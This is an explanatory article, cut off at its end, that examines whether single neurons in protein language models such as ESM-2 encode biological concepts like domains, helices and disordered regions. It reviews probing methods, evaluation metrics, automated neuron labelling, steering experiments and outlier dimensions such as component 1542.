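# Do individual neurons in protein language models encode biological concepts?

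## What neurons, concepts and probes are in a protein language model

A protein language model is a neural network trained to predict amino acids in protein sequences, either hidden ones or the next one in the chain. Its training doesn't include information about what the proteins do or what shape they take. Biologists nevertheless use such models to predict structures and design new proteins. Hunklinger and Ferruz (2025) point out in *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models for Sequence Design* that the models are often black boxes, which makes it hard to know what a prediction is based on.

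A protein language model computes a list of numbers for each amino acid in a sequence. A very simple classifier can use one of these lists to predict, often accurately, whether the amino acid is in a zinc finger, a helix or a stretch with no fixed structure. The list therefore contains this information, but researchers disagree about whether it is in a single number, a handful of numbers or a pattern across the whole list. They disagree partly because "neuron" has two meanings in this literature and because the same result can score well on one measure and poorly on another.

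### Residues and masked prediction

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes. There are 20 standard amino acids, each with its own letter, so a protein's sequence can be written as a string of letters. Each amino acid in the chain is called a residue. Language models for text first split the text into pieces called tokens. In protein models, each residue can be a token (Villegas Garcia, 2025, *Protein Language Models*).

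The example throughout will be ESM-2, a family of models from Meta. Lin, Akin and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic-level protein structure with a language model*, trained it by hiding a random 15% of the residues in each sequence and having the model guess them from the rest. With M for the set of hidden positions, the quantity that training minimises is

L = −Σ log p(xᵢ | all residues outside M), summed over the positions i in M.

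If the model gives the correct amino acid a probability of 0.5, that position adds about 0.7 to the loss. A probability of 0.05, equivalent to guessing at random among the 20 amino acids, adds about 3.0. Lin and colleagues report perplexity, which is roughly the number of amino acids left as plausible options. It is 20 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The smallest ESM-2 model, with 8 million parameters, has a perplexity of 10.45, and the largest, with 15 billion, has a perplexity of 6.37.

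The training data contain only sequences, so any biology in the model must be there because it helps the model fill in hidden amino acids. For example, in the most common type of zinc finger, two cysteines and two histidines hold a zinc ion. If one of the cysteines is hidden, the model can infer it from the rest of the motif, provided that something inside the network marks the stretch as a zinc finger. This is a reason to expect such a mark to exist, but not to expect it in any particular form, because the loss is the same whether the mark takes up one number or three hundred.

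### How a layer updates a residue's vector

ESM-2 is a transformer, like most text models. It first turns each residue into a vector, which has 320 numbers in the 8M model. At this point all cysteines have the same vector. A stack of layers then revises the vectors, and each layer does so in two steps.

The attention step moves information between positions, so a cysteine's vector can include information about a histidine farther along the chain. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from each residue's vector. It compares each residue's query with the keys of all the others, converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted average of the values to that residue's vector.

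The feed-forward step works on each residue separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, passes each of those through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to the original length. With x for the vector that enters the layer and x′ for the one that leaves it:

u = x + Attention(norm(x))

z = φ(A · norm(u) + a)

x′ = u + B · z + b

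Here "norm" rescales the vector, A and B are the two matrices, a and b are constant offsets, and φ is the nonlinearity. In ESM-2, φ is GELU, a function that is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and leaves strongly positive ones almost unchanged. Both steps add to the vector rather than replacing it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, an output stage converts each residue's vector into probabilities for the 20 amino acids.

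The layer counts and vector lengths below come from Meta's *Evolutionary Scale Modeling*, the code repository for the models. The last column follows from ESM-2's design, in which the feed-forward step is four times as wide as the residual stream.

| ESM-2 model | Layers | Embedding components per residue | Feed-forward neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8M | 6 | 320 | 1,280 |
| 650M | 33 | 1,280 | 5,120 |
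| 3B | 36 | 2,560 | 10,240 |

### The two things called a neuron

An embedding component is one of the numbers in the vector that a layer outputs, x′ in the equations above. A feed-forward neuron is one of the numbers in z, after the nonlinearity. Papers use "neuron" for either one. In *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, a survey of work on text models, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) use the word for a single output dimension of any part of the network. Their example is the 768 outputs of a layer in the text model BERT, which are embedding components. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of how protein models detect repeated segments, uses the word only for feed-forward neurons. Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, test both and keep them separate, which is the safest practice.

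The distinction matters because there is a decent theoretical reason to expect feed-forward neurons to correspond to concepts, but only a weak one to expect this of embedding components.

The nonlinearity in a feed-forward layer acts on each neuron separately, so each neuron has its own threshold and can stay near zero on most residues and switch on for a few. A mixture of several neurons has no such threshold. For example, suppose two neurons have inputs (1, −1) and, to keep the arithmetic simple, the nonlinearity sets negative numbers to zero. The output is (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which the nonlinearity leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The result depends on which axes the nonlinearity acts along, so the neuron axes differ from other directions, and a network can easily mark whether a residue has some property by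 giving that property its own neuron.

No function of this kind acts on the residual stream. If we applied the same rotation to every vector in the stream, and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or adds to it to undo the rotation, the model's predictions would not change. (Normalisation makes the adjustment more complicated, but it doesn't give the original axes a special role.) Yet each embedding component would now be a mixture of the old ones, so a component that had tracked zinc fingers perfectly would no longer do so. The architecture therefore gives no reason to expect a concept to align with component 17 rather than with any other direction in the space.

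Training does favour the embedding axes somewhat. Adam, the usual optimiser for these models, sets a separate step size for each weight, so its updates depend on the choice of axes. Villegas Garcia also found outlier dimensions in protein models, which are embedding components with consistently far larger values than the others. These would be odd if the axes were completely arbitrary. The argument for feed-forward neurons supports a tendency at most, because a neuron can have its own threshold and still respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

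### Where the concepts come from

A concept here is a property that a database or a formula assigns to residues or proteins. The most common source is Swiss-Prot, the part of the UniProt database that experts curate by hand. Villegas Garcia reports that Swiss-Prot has more than 573,000 sequences in the 2025_03 release, compared with more than 253 million in the computer-annotated part. Swiss-Prot entries mark binding sites, the active sites of enzymes, segments that cross a membrane, helices and strands, and bonds between cysteines, among other features.

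Pfam is a collection of protein families and domains. Each entry has an alignment of known examples and a statistical profile used to score how well a new sequence fits. InterPro combines Pfam with several similar databases. MobiDB covers intrinsically disordered regions, which are stretches of a protein that do not settle into a stable shape. Its data come from both experiments and prediction programs.

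Some of these labels are better evidence than others. When a MobiDB label comes from a prediction program, a classifier that reproduces it has matched that program's output for the same sequence, not an experimental result. Much the same is true of a match to a Pfam profile. Even in Swiss-Prot, a missing label may only mean that no curator has checked that protein yet.

Some concepts can be computed directly from the sequence, without a database. Hinjos and Urcelay use ten such properties of whole proteins, including average hydrophobicity and net charge. They exclude amino acid identity as trivially decodable because the model receives it as input. A similar concern applies to some Swiss-Prot labels, such as those for stretches rich in proline or in acidic residues. A neuron that tracked only the local amount of proline could do well on the proline label.

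Identifying a protein's family is a different task from identifying its domains. A family label applies to a whole protein and groups it with relatives of common descent. A domain is a stretch of residues within a protein, which Villegas Garcia defines as a conserved region that acts as an independent structural and functional unit. One protein can contain several domains, and a domain such as SH3 occurs in many otherwise quite different proteins. The distinction is somewhat less clear in databases, since many entries in Pfam, nominally a database of families, describe a single domain.

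Testing a neuron for a domain means checking whether its values separate the residues inside the domain from those outside. Testing it for a family requires one number per protein, usually the neuron's average over the residues, which is how Meta's repository computes its whole-sequence vectors. Averaging can hide a local signal. For example, a neuron with value 4 on ten residues of a 400-residue protein, and 0 elsewhere, has an average of 0.1. Averaging also discards position, so a good score on "does this protein contain an SH3 domain?" does not show that the neuron marks where the domain is.

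The choice of negative examples can cause the same confusion. If the negative residues all come from other proteins, a neuron that is active along the whole length of every protein in some family will look like a domain detector. Hinjos and Urcelay guard against this by taking positives and negatives from the same proteins.

### Probes for one neuron, a few neurons and a whole layer

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations of a finished model, without changing the model. The standard choice is logistic regression. Let h be the list of activations for one residue, hⱼ the value of neuron j, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which turns any number into a probability. A single-neuron probe estimates the probability that the residue has the concept as

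P = σ(w·hⱼ + b),

with one weight w and one offset b to learn. A k-sparse probe uses k selected neurons:

P = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₖhₖ + b),

where the neurons are renumbered so that the selected ones come first. A full-layer probe has the same form with every embedding component of the layer in the sum, so on ESM-2 3B it learns 2,560 weights and an offset.

All three probes are linear, and the smaller ones are special cases of the full-layer probe with most of the weights set to zero. A full-layer probe can therefore never fit its training data worse than a probe on some of the same components, so its higher score is not very informative. The useful measure is how much of that score remains when the probe can use only one neuron, or five.

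Even the 8M model's 320 components allow about 27 billion sets of five, so nobody tests them all to find the best one. One shortcut ranks neurons by how far their average value differs between residues with and without the concept. Another trains a full-layer probe and keeps the neurons with the largest weights. In their survey, Sajjad and colleagues explain that this second ranking depends on how the training penalises large weights. A penalty on their absolute values (L1) tends to pick out a few specialised neurons, while a penalty on their squares (L2) spreads the weight over groups that vary together. They also recommend standardising the activations first, because a neuron with large values needs only a small weight. Since a better search might find a better set, a k-sparse probe gives only a lower limit on what k neurons can do.

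Large probes have a different weakness. A probe with 2,561 adjustable numbers and few examples can memorise its training set, and its success then reflects the probe more than the model. Researchers check for this with control tasks, in which the labels are arbitrary and a high score can only come from memorisation. Even when a probe of any size shows that information is decodable, the model may not use that information.

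### Selecting on one set of proteins, scoring on another

Picking the best neuron out of many can make a useless neuron look informative. Suppose 1,280 neurons have nothing to do with a concept, so each should score 0.50, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of the 1,280 scores will be about 0.57. When that neuron is measured again on new proteins, its score will drop back to about 0.50.

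The rule is therefore to select a neuron on one set of proteins and score it on another. Hinjos and Urcelay follow this rule for 110 Swiss-Prot concepts, most of them domains and motifs. They divide their proteins into eight parts and use four for training. For each concept, they shortlist up to 512 units by the gap between average activations and fit a one-unit logistic probe to each. They keep the unit that does best in cross-validation (training on four fifths of the data and checking on the remaining fifth, five times), then score it on the other four parts.

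A probe's training and test sets have to contain different proteins. Neighbouring residues share most of their context, so a probe trained on one could predict the other too easily. Near-identical relatives of a protein can still end up in both sets. Tools such as MMseqs2 can group sequences by similarity so that each group is kept in one set.

### Precision, recall, F1 and AUC

Suppose that a test set has 1,000 residues and 250 of them lie in some domain. The prevalence, p, is 0.25. A probe flags 200 residues and is right about 150 of them. Precision is the share of flagged residues that really are in the domain, here 150/200. Recall is the share of the domain's residues that the probe flags, 150/250. F1 combines the two:

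F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Classifier | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The probe | 150 | 50 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Always yes | 250 | 750 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Coin flip | 125 | 375 | 125 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The middle row deserves attention. A classifier that flags every residue has learned nothing, and it gets 0.40. Its precision is just the prevalence and its recall is 1, so

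F1 = 2p/(1 + p).

At a prevalence of one half, that comes to 0.67, the same as the probe's score in the table. At 1%, which is closer to the prevalence of binding sites, it is 0.02. An F1 score reported without the prevalence is close to meaningless, and so is a comparison of F1 scores between a common concept and a rare one.

F1 can also fall sharply when a domain is rarer, even if the probe's error rates stay the same. The probe in the table flags 60% of the domain's residues and about 6.7% of the others. At those rates, in a set of 10,000 residues with only 100 in the domain, it would find 60 of the 100 but also produce about 660 false positives, and its F1 would fall from 0.67 to 0.15.

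AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen residue with the concept gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it, with ties counting half. If three residues with the concept score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and three without it score 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, the residue with the concept scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. The always-yes classifier gives every residue the same score, so every pair is a tie and its AUC is 0.5 whatever the prevalence.

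AUC also needs no cut-off between yes and no, which is why Hinjos and Urcelay prefer it. Computing it for a single neuron hardly requires a probe. The logistic formula preserves the order of the neuron's values (or reverses it, if the weight is negative), so the AUC just measures how well the raw activation ranks the residues. But AUC can make a probe look more useful than it is. The probe with 660 false alarms for 60 hits has the same AUC as before, even though eleven of every twelve residues it flags are not binding sites.

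### One neuron, a few neurons, or a direction across many

A full-layer probe multiplies each component of a residue's vector by a weight and adds the results, which amounts to measuring how far the vector extends in one direction. A single-neuron probe does the same along one neuron's axis. The dispute is therefore about which directions represent concepts, and the three kinds of probe can help distinguish between the possible answers.

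The table illustrates this with an idealised layer of 320 neurons that have independent, normally distributed noise. A probe on the full layer can read the concept with an AUC of 0.99. The table gives the best possible AUC for probes that use fewer neurons, depending on which neurons carry the signal.

| Where the signal sits | Best single neuron | Best ten neurons | All 320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one neuron | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
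| In ten neurons, equally | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| In all 320, equally | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.99 |

Real neurons are correlated and their signals are uneven, so actual results fall between the rows. A researcher could easily present a single neuron with an AUC of 0.77 as a concept neuron, even though it holds only a tenth of the signal in this example.

If the first row is right for many concepts, a biologist could inspect a protein model one neuron at a time. Sajjad and colleagues call these focused neurons. They call those in the middle row group neurons, and the main task there would be to find the right small set for each concept. If the last row is right, the individual neuron is the wrong thing to look at. This is expected under superposition, where a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. Researchers built sparse autoencoders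 for this situation, to learn a large dictionary of directions that can be used in place of the neurons.

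## The case that single neurons encode biological concepts

The case for single neurons rests on two claims. The first is that some neurons take high values mainly on residues or proteins that share a nameable property. The second is that changing those neurons' values changes the model's output in the direction expected from that property.

### A unit in UniRep that separates helices from sheets

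An early example comes from UniRep, a recurrent network older than ESM-2. Alley, Khimulya and colleagues (2019), in *Unified rational protein engineering with sequence-only deep representation learning*, trained it to predict the next amino acid in about 24 million protein sequences. UniRep reads a protein one residue at a time, updating a running summary of 1,900 numbers, called hidden units, at each step. Hidden units are more like feed-forward neurons than embedding components, because the network's nonlinear functions act on each unit separately.

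Alley and colleagues looked for units in UniRep that track secondary structure by running the model on 3,720 single-domain proteins with known structures and correlating the units' values with the helices and sheets at each position. Unit 341 had a correlation of 0.33 with helices and −0.35 with sheets. They then cut out about 14,000 helices and 20,000 sheet segments, with some of the sequence on either side, and averaged the unit's value at each relative position. They interpreted the profiles as evidence that the unit tracks helices and sheets as wholes, and not just the amino acids common in them. The unit also tracked the helices of an artificial protein, although artificial proteins make up only about one in ten million of the training sequences.

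The correlation is too high to be explained by chance in a search of 1,900 units. Even if each protein counted as a single observation, the best of 1,900 irrelevant units would typically reach only about 0.06. The correlation is still modest. Typically, about a third of residues are in helices and a quarter in sheets. With those proportions, and if the unit's values follow a bell curve of the same width in each group, the AUC would be about 0.70 for telling helix residues from all others and about 0.80 for telling them from sheet residues. Part of the shortfall may come from UniRep's design, since a network that processes a sequence from left to right has no information about the second half of a helix when it reaches the middle.

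This evidence is purely correlational, and Alley and colleagues did not think that a single unit generally encoded each property. They thought that several units probably encoded solvent accessibility, which is how exposed a residue is to the surrounding water, so they fitted a sparse linear combination of units instead of looking for a single one.

### Neurons that matter for classifying enzymes

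Nori, Singireddy and Ten Have (2023), in *Identification of Knowledge Neurons in Protein Language Models*, took the opposite approach and looked for neurons that matter for a task without first naming what those neurons represent. They added a linear classifier to the 8M version of ESM-2 and trained the whole model further to sort enzymes into six classes by the type of reaction they speed up. They set aside a random fifth of their 11,731 sequences for testing.

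Their neurons are the units in the layers that compute the queries, keys and values for attention. The theoretical argument for feed-forward neurons does not apply to this third kind of unit, because no nonlinearity acts on each one separately.

Nori and colleagues compared two ways of ranking these neurons. The simpler one uses the average size of a neuron's activation over the test proteins. The other uses integrated gradients, a method for estimating how much a model's output depends on one of its parts. Let w be one of a neuron's weights, w̄ the value it has after training, and P(w) the probability that the model gives to the correct enzyme class when the weight is w and all the others stay fixed. The score is

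IG = w̄ · ∫ P′(αw̄) dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

This integral adds up the effect on P as the weight grows from zero to its trained value, so it equals P(w̄) − P(0), the amount by which the probability would fall if that weight were set to zero. The researchers approximated the integral with a sum, then averaged the results over the test proteins and over each neuron's weights.

They kept the top-ranked neurons and set all the other query, key and value neurons to zero. This tests whether the top-ranked neurons are enough by themselves, rather than whether the model needs them. The table shows the model's accuracy after this change.

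| Share of neurons kept | Random choice | Largest activations | Largest integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.913 |
| 50% | 0.180 | 0.285 | 0.355 |
| 25% | 0.088 | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| 10% | 0.187 | 0.289 | 0.289 |
| 1% | 0.187 | 0.297 | 0.297 |

Both rankings beat random choice at every size, so some of these neurons matter more than others. But the best half of the neurons scores only 0.355, compared with 0.167 for guessing among six equal classes. If a small set of neurons held the model's information about enzymes, keeping the best half of all the neurons should give a much higher score.

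In the bottom rows, random choice gives exactly the same accuracy at 10% and 1%, and the two rankings give the same accuracy as each other at 1%. This would happen if the smallest models put every enzyme in the same class, because the accuracy would then equal that class's share of the test set. However, 0.297 could be such a share only if the classes were less even than Nori and colleagues report. Nori and colleagues also ranked the neurons on the same test proteins that they used to measure accuracy, and the integrated gradients used the correct answers. Some of the advantage over random choice could therefore come from selecting neurons on the test set.

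When Nori and colleagues kept half of the neurons, most of those they removed were in the value layers, and when they kept 1%, almost all the remaining neurons were in the key layers. They suggest that the key neurons recognise sequence motifs typical of particular enzymes, but they didn't test this, and they leave the question of what each neuron encodes to future work. Another possible explanation for the result with the activation ranking is that keys tend to be larger numbers than values. The experiment supports the claim that neurons differ in importance, but it provides little evidence about whether they encode biological concepts.

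### Neurons for amino acids and their likely substitutes

*Induction Meets Biology* reports a cleaner version of the same kind of experiment and links importance to named properties. ESM-3 and ESM-C, two successors to ESM-2, predict a hidden residue in a segment that occurs twice in the protein, so the other copy reveals the answer.

For each protein, the researchers made a corrupted version in which every residue of the other copy became its closest substitute in BLOSUM62, a table that scores how readily one amino acid replaces another in evolution. To remove a component of the network, they gave it the value that it has on the corrupted sequence. This disturbs the model less than setting the component to zero. With L for the average log probability of the correct amino acid, they measured

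F = (L with some components removed − L with all removed) / (L of the full model − L with all removed).

F is 1 if no performance is lost. They first found a set of attention heads and feed-forward blocks with an F of at least 0.85, then removed feed-forward neurons from that set. Keeping only about 3% of the neurons in each layer preserved almost all the performance. They evaluated the components on different proteins from those used to find them.

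Some of the important neurons are active on one particular amino acid, some on a group of amino acids that have similar chemistry or often replace each other in evolution, and some on residues inside a repeat. This is probably the best evidence that feed-forward neurons in a protein model can be both selective and useful to the model.

The experiment does not show that single neurons encode concepts such as domains or binding sites. In ESM-3, 3,394 neurons were consistently important, so the experiment does not show that any one of them matters much by itself. The properties are also close to the input, and Hinjos and Urcelay left amino acid identity out of their own tests for this reason. Neurons sensitive to secondary structure were involved in ESM-3 but not in ESM-C. The researchers relate this difference to training, since ESM-3, unlike ESM-C and ESM-2, was also trained on protein structures.

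### A written label for every neuron in ESM-2

Banerjee, Martinez and colleagues (2025) present the most ambitious version of the single-neuron view in *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models*. They gave every neuron in three sizes of ESM-2 (8M, 35M and 3B) a one-sentence English description.

They began with 500,000 proteins from UniProt. Each had database annotations, such as its location in the cell and the reaction it speeds up, and properties computed from its sequence, such as charge and molecular weight. They ran the proteins through ESM-2 and recorded how strongly each whole protein activated each neuron.

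A language model, GPT-4.1-nano, then received the proteins that activated a neuron most, along with their annotations, and proposed several descriptions of what they had in common. To choose among these, Banerjee and colleagues trained a second language model, the simulator, to predict the neuron's activation on a scale from 0 to 10 from a description, a new protein and that protein's annotations. The description whose predicted activations correlated best with the real ones became the label.

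Banerjee and colleagues' sample from the 35M model includes a neuron for flagellins, the proteins that make up bacterial flagella, one for proteins that start DNA replication, and one for proteins with a high charge and a large share of beta sheet. Words for simple chemical properties, such as "charge", are most common in the labels of early layers, and words for functions, such as "replication", in those of late layers. Some structural terms, such as "supercoiling", appear only in the labels of the larger models. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that larger models capture rarer features, but the 3B model also has 48 times as many neurons as the 8M model. A term that fits one neuron in 5,000 would probably not appear among the 8M model's 1,920 embedding components, but would appear about 18 times among the 3B model's 92,160.

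It isn't clear which kind of neuron the labels describe. Banerjee and colleagues recorded the output of every linear layer, which would cover several kinds, and they report hundreds of thousands of neurons in total, more than the roughly 100,000 embedding components in the three models combined. Yet the six neurons in the sample all have numbers below 480, the length of a residue's vector in the 35M model. If they were picked at random from the 1,920 feed-forward neurons in each layer, all six would fall below 480 about once in 4,000 tries.

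The labels are also less well tested than the method suggests. Banerjee and colleagues use the simulator's correlations to rank descriptions, but they don't report how high the winning correlations are, so a top-ranked description could still be poor. The simulator also receives the protein and its annotations, so it could predict some activations without using the description.

Another problem is that each label describes whole proteins. Flagellins from different bacteria share an ancestor, a shape, a function and much of their sequence, and a neuron that responded to any one of these would get the same label.

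### Changing the labelled neurons

Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether a neuron's label predicts its effect on the output. To steer towards a property, they had a language model use the labels to choose neurons that would be useful for it. They started from a random sequence, hid some of its residues, and ran it through ESM-2, replacing the activation z of each chosen neuron with a·z + b. They then filled in the hidden residues by sampling from ESM-2's predictions, and repeated the process many times.

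They tried this with molecular weight, average hydrophobicity, and the instability index, which estimates a protein's stability from its pairs of adjacent residues. For each property, they steered once with neurons labelled "high" and once with neurons labelled "low". The property values from the two runs diverged for all three properties in both the 8M and the 35M model, while steering randomly chosen neurons without a relevant label produced no such trend. The labels evidently carry some information about what the neurons do, and UniRep's unit 341 lacks comparable evidence.

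The amount of information is harder to judge. The interventions were large, with a set to 10 in the 35M model and 200 in the 8M model, far outside the neurons' normal range. They also changed all the neurons with a matching label together, so the effect can be attributed only to the group.

The result for molecular weight is puzzling. Among natural proteins, weight depends mostly on length, so a neuron labeled "high molecular weight" probably responds to long proteins. But steering only fills in hidden residues, which cannot make a sequence longer. It can raise the weight only by choosing heavier amino acids, such as tryptophan, and this changes the protein's composition rather than its length.

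A further test used negative values of a and b to reverse the neurons' activations. If a neuron encodes low hydrophobicity, reversing its activation should make the sequence more hydrophobic, and it did. Reversal had no clear effect on the instability index. Reversing either the "high" or the "low" neurons increased molecular weight, which fits poorly with the idea that they encode opposite ends of one scale.

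The structural results are weaker. Banerjee and colleagues steered one sequence towards helices and another towards strands, the extended segments that make up sheets. They checked both with PSIPRED, a program that predicts secondary structure from sequence. It predicted five helices in the helix-steered sequence, covering 34% of the protein, but also three strands. In the strand-steered sequence, it predicted four strands and one helix.

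They also generated 100 sequences by steering neurons whose labels mention zinc fingers, and one contained the complete motif of two cysteines and two histidines with the right spacing. That is close to chance, since 100 random sequences of 100 residues each, with all 20 amino acids equally common, would contain about 0.4 such motifs on average. If steering only doubled the shares of cysteine and histidine to 10% each, the expected number would be about 7.

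None of these proteins is likely to fold. Banerjee and colleagues calculated folding energies of about 100, 113 and 172 kcal/mol for the helix, strand and zinc finger examples, compared with a typical range of 5 to 15. The steering changed which amino acids the model chose, but these results don't show that it produced a working helix or zinc finger.

### The activations below the top

A neuron's strongest activations are a tiny part of what it does, though they are a natural place to look for its meaning. For example, if GPT-4.1-nano's input covered a neuron's top 50 proteins, that would be 0.01% of the 500,000.

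In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much this leaves out in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set each neuron to zero in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on every image in a test set. They then ranked the images by how strongly each one activated the neuron and calculated how much of the neuron's total effect came from the top-ranked images.

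| Images with the strongest activations | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

The top 15 images each have almost nine times the effect of an average image, but together they account for about 0.25% of the neuron's total effect. A label based on them can still be fairly accurate if the neuron responds to similar things at weaker activations. One neuron that Oikarinen and Weng examined responds to birds throughout, with different kinds of bird at different strengths. Another responds most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals, so a label based on its top images would leave out the animals.

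The same percentages may not hold for ESM-2, which is a different kind of network with a different kind of input. But the labelling method of Banerjee and colleagues can also miss a neuron's other roles, and two of its features make this more likely. They kept only the proteins that activated each neuron most and least, so they could easily miss a second role in the middle of the range. Their prompt also told GPT-4.1-nano to name the one or two most important shared features and disregard any that varied between the proteins. With this method, even a neuron with several unrelated roles will get a simple label.

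Even so, many labels include more than one property. Four of the six in the sample combine two, such as a location in the chloroplast and a role in binding RNA. Banerjee and colleagues write on their poster for the same work that "Neurons often contain multiple features". They also use this to explain the stray strands in the helix-steered protein, since some neurons have labels for both helices and strands.

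Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to its whole range of activations, and testing how well that sum predicts the neuron's activations on new inputs. Researchers could do the same for a protein model, using Swiss-Prot labels instead of image categories, to get a much better idea of how many neurons have one role.

### Selective neurons and dedicated neurons

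So far, there is much better evidence that individual neurons are selective for biological concepts than that they are dedicated to them. A neuron is selective for a concept if its values are reliably higher (or lower) where the concept is present. It is dedicated to the concept if it is selective for it and does nothing else.

A made-up example shows how much these can differ. Of 10,000 residues, 100 are in zinc fingers and 1,000 are in segments that cross a membrane. A feed-forward neuron has a value of 9 on the zinc finger residues, 3 on the membrane residues and 0 on the rest. The neuron's value is higher on every zinc finger residue than on any other residue, so its AUC for zinc fingers is 1.00, the maximum. Its 50 strongest activations are all in zinc fingers, so any labelling method based on them would label it a zinc finger neuron.

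But ten of every eleven residues on which the neuron is active are in membrane segments. A feed-forward neuron adds to a residue's vector in proportion to the neuron's value, so about three quarters of this neuron's total contribution (3,000 out of 3,900) also goes to membrane residues. Switching it off to study zinc fingers would mostly change how the model represents membrane proteins.

A single-neuron score can also underrate a selective neuron. Suppose another neuron is active on 20 of the 100 zinc finger residues, all from one unusual subtype, and on nothing else. The other 80 residues tie with the negatives at zero, so its AUC for "zinc finger" is only 0.60. The database has no label for the subtype, so the neuron looks mediocre. Single-neuron scores, such as those Hinjos and Urcelay computed for 110 concepts, therefore measure how well a neuron matches the categories biologists have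 chosen, and a neuron with a low score may still have a clear meaning.

To tell a selective neuron from a dedicated one, a researcher has to check its values on all kinds of residues, including those its label does not mention, and then see what else changes when the neuron's value changes. Even a clear effect would not show whether the model normally uses the neuron that way. Few neurons in protein models have been studied this closely. One is component 1542 of ESM-2, which appears to track disordered regions.

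## One neuron and disordered regions in ESM-2

Component 1542 is one of the 2,560 embedding components of ESM-2 3B. Villegas Garcia found that its values are far larger than those of a typical component and that, at layer 20, it predicts disordered regions better than any other single component. This makes it one of the few embedding components linked to a specific biological concept, although the two findings could have separate explanations.

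### Regions without a stable shape

Intrinsically disordered regions, which keep moving between many shapes, are common. Piovesan, Del Conte and colleagues (2024), in *MOBIDB in 2025*, estimate that they make up about 30% of the proteins of eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) reports that in humans they make up roughly 30% of all residues, and that over 60% of proteins have at least one. Their flexibility lets them bind to several partners, and many contain sites that cells use for signalling.

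Disordered regions also have a recognisable amino acid composition. Zhao and Kurgan (2022), in *Compositional Bias of Intrinsically Disordered Proteins and Regions and Their Predictions*, compared disordered and ordered residues in 652 proteins. Proline, glutamate, serine and lysine were more common in disordered regions, while tryptophan, phenylalanine, tyrosine, isoleucine and methionine were more common in ordered ones. Bulky hydrophobic residues usually pack together in a protein's core, so a stretch with few of them has little to hold it in place. Short disordered regions tend to be near the ends of the chain. A neuron that tracked only composition or position could therefore appear to detect disorder.

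### Very large activations in text models and protein models

Researchers first described components like 1542 in text models. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) reported that BERT and its relatives have a few outlier dimensions, which keep the same index through most of the layers. In the standard version of BERT, they are components 308 and 381. To test whether these components matter, the researchers zeroed the scale and offset of one component at a time in each layer's final normalisation step. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, this changes only 24 numbers. Zeroing them for the most important outlier raised the loss from 1.99 to 5.23, while zeroing them for an ordinary component raised it to 2.03 on average.

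*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a related phenomenon. A massive activation is a value in one component on one token that exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In the text model LLaMA2-7B, these values appear in only two components, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break.

When Sun and colleagues set the massive activations in the larger LLaMA2-13B to zero, its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.88 to 5,729. Setting them to their average values instead left perplexity at 4.88. The model's performance evidently depends on these values being large, but not on their small differences between inputs. They act like a constant offset, or bias term, and also draw attention towards the tokens that have them.

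Outlier dimensions are large on most tokens, while massive activations occur on very few. Sun and colleagues found no overlap between the two in the LLaMA2 models. The distinction is less clear in GPT2-Medium, where the same components are unusually large on every token and most extreme on the first, according to *From Attention to Activation* (2024).

Early signs of similar behaviour appeared in protein models. *Exploring Post-Training Quantization of Protein Language Models* (2023) reports wide and lopsided ranges of activations in ESMFold, a structure predictor built on ESM-2. *LC-PLM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports activations above 400 in some layers of ESM-2 650M, but none that large in its own protein model, which uses a design called Mamba instead of attention. That model matches or beats ESM-2 on many tasks, so very large activations are probably a feature of transformers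 rather than a requirement for learning about proteins.

*TurboESM* (Hu, Wang and Liu, 2026) also reports outlier components in ESM-2 650M and suggests that they encode properties of the whole sequence, such as overall charge or hydrophobicity. A component that encoded only such properties would have the same value at every position in a protein, so it couldn't distinguish the protein's disordered regions from the rest.

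### Component 1542 and the disorder probes

Villegas Garcia ran ESM-2 3B on 3,513 proteins from MobiDB with "Gold" disorder labels, which come from manual curation or from close relatives of curated proteins. The labels combine several sources, and a residue counts as disordered if any source marks it as disordered.

The average value of component 1542 is several orders of magnitude above the others, and this outlier stays at the same index across layers, probably because a large value in the residual stream persists unless a later layer cancels it. In one protein that Villegas Garcia plots, the component's values reach the thousands. They are even higher on the markers that ESM-2 adds at the start and end of each sequence, similar to the pattern in GPT2-Medium.

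The plotted protein has two disordered regions. In these regions, the component's values in the last layers differ more from one layer to the next than in the rest of the protein, and they seem to change less from one residue to the next. However, the disorder labels in this plot are predictions that AlphaFold-RSA made from AlphaFold's structures, not experimental results.

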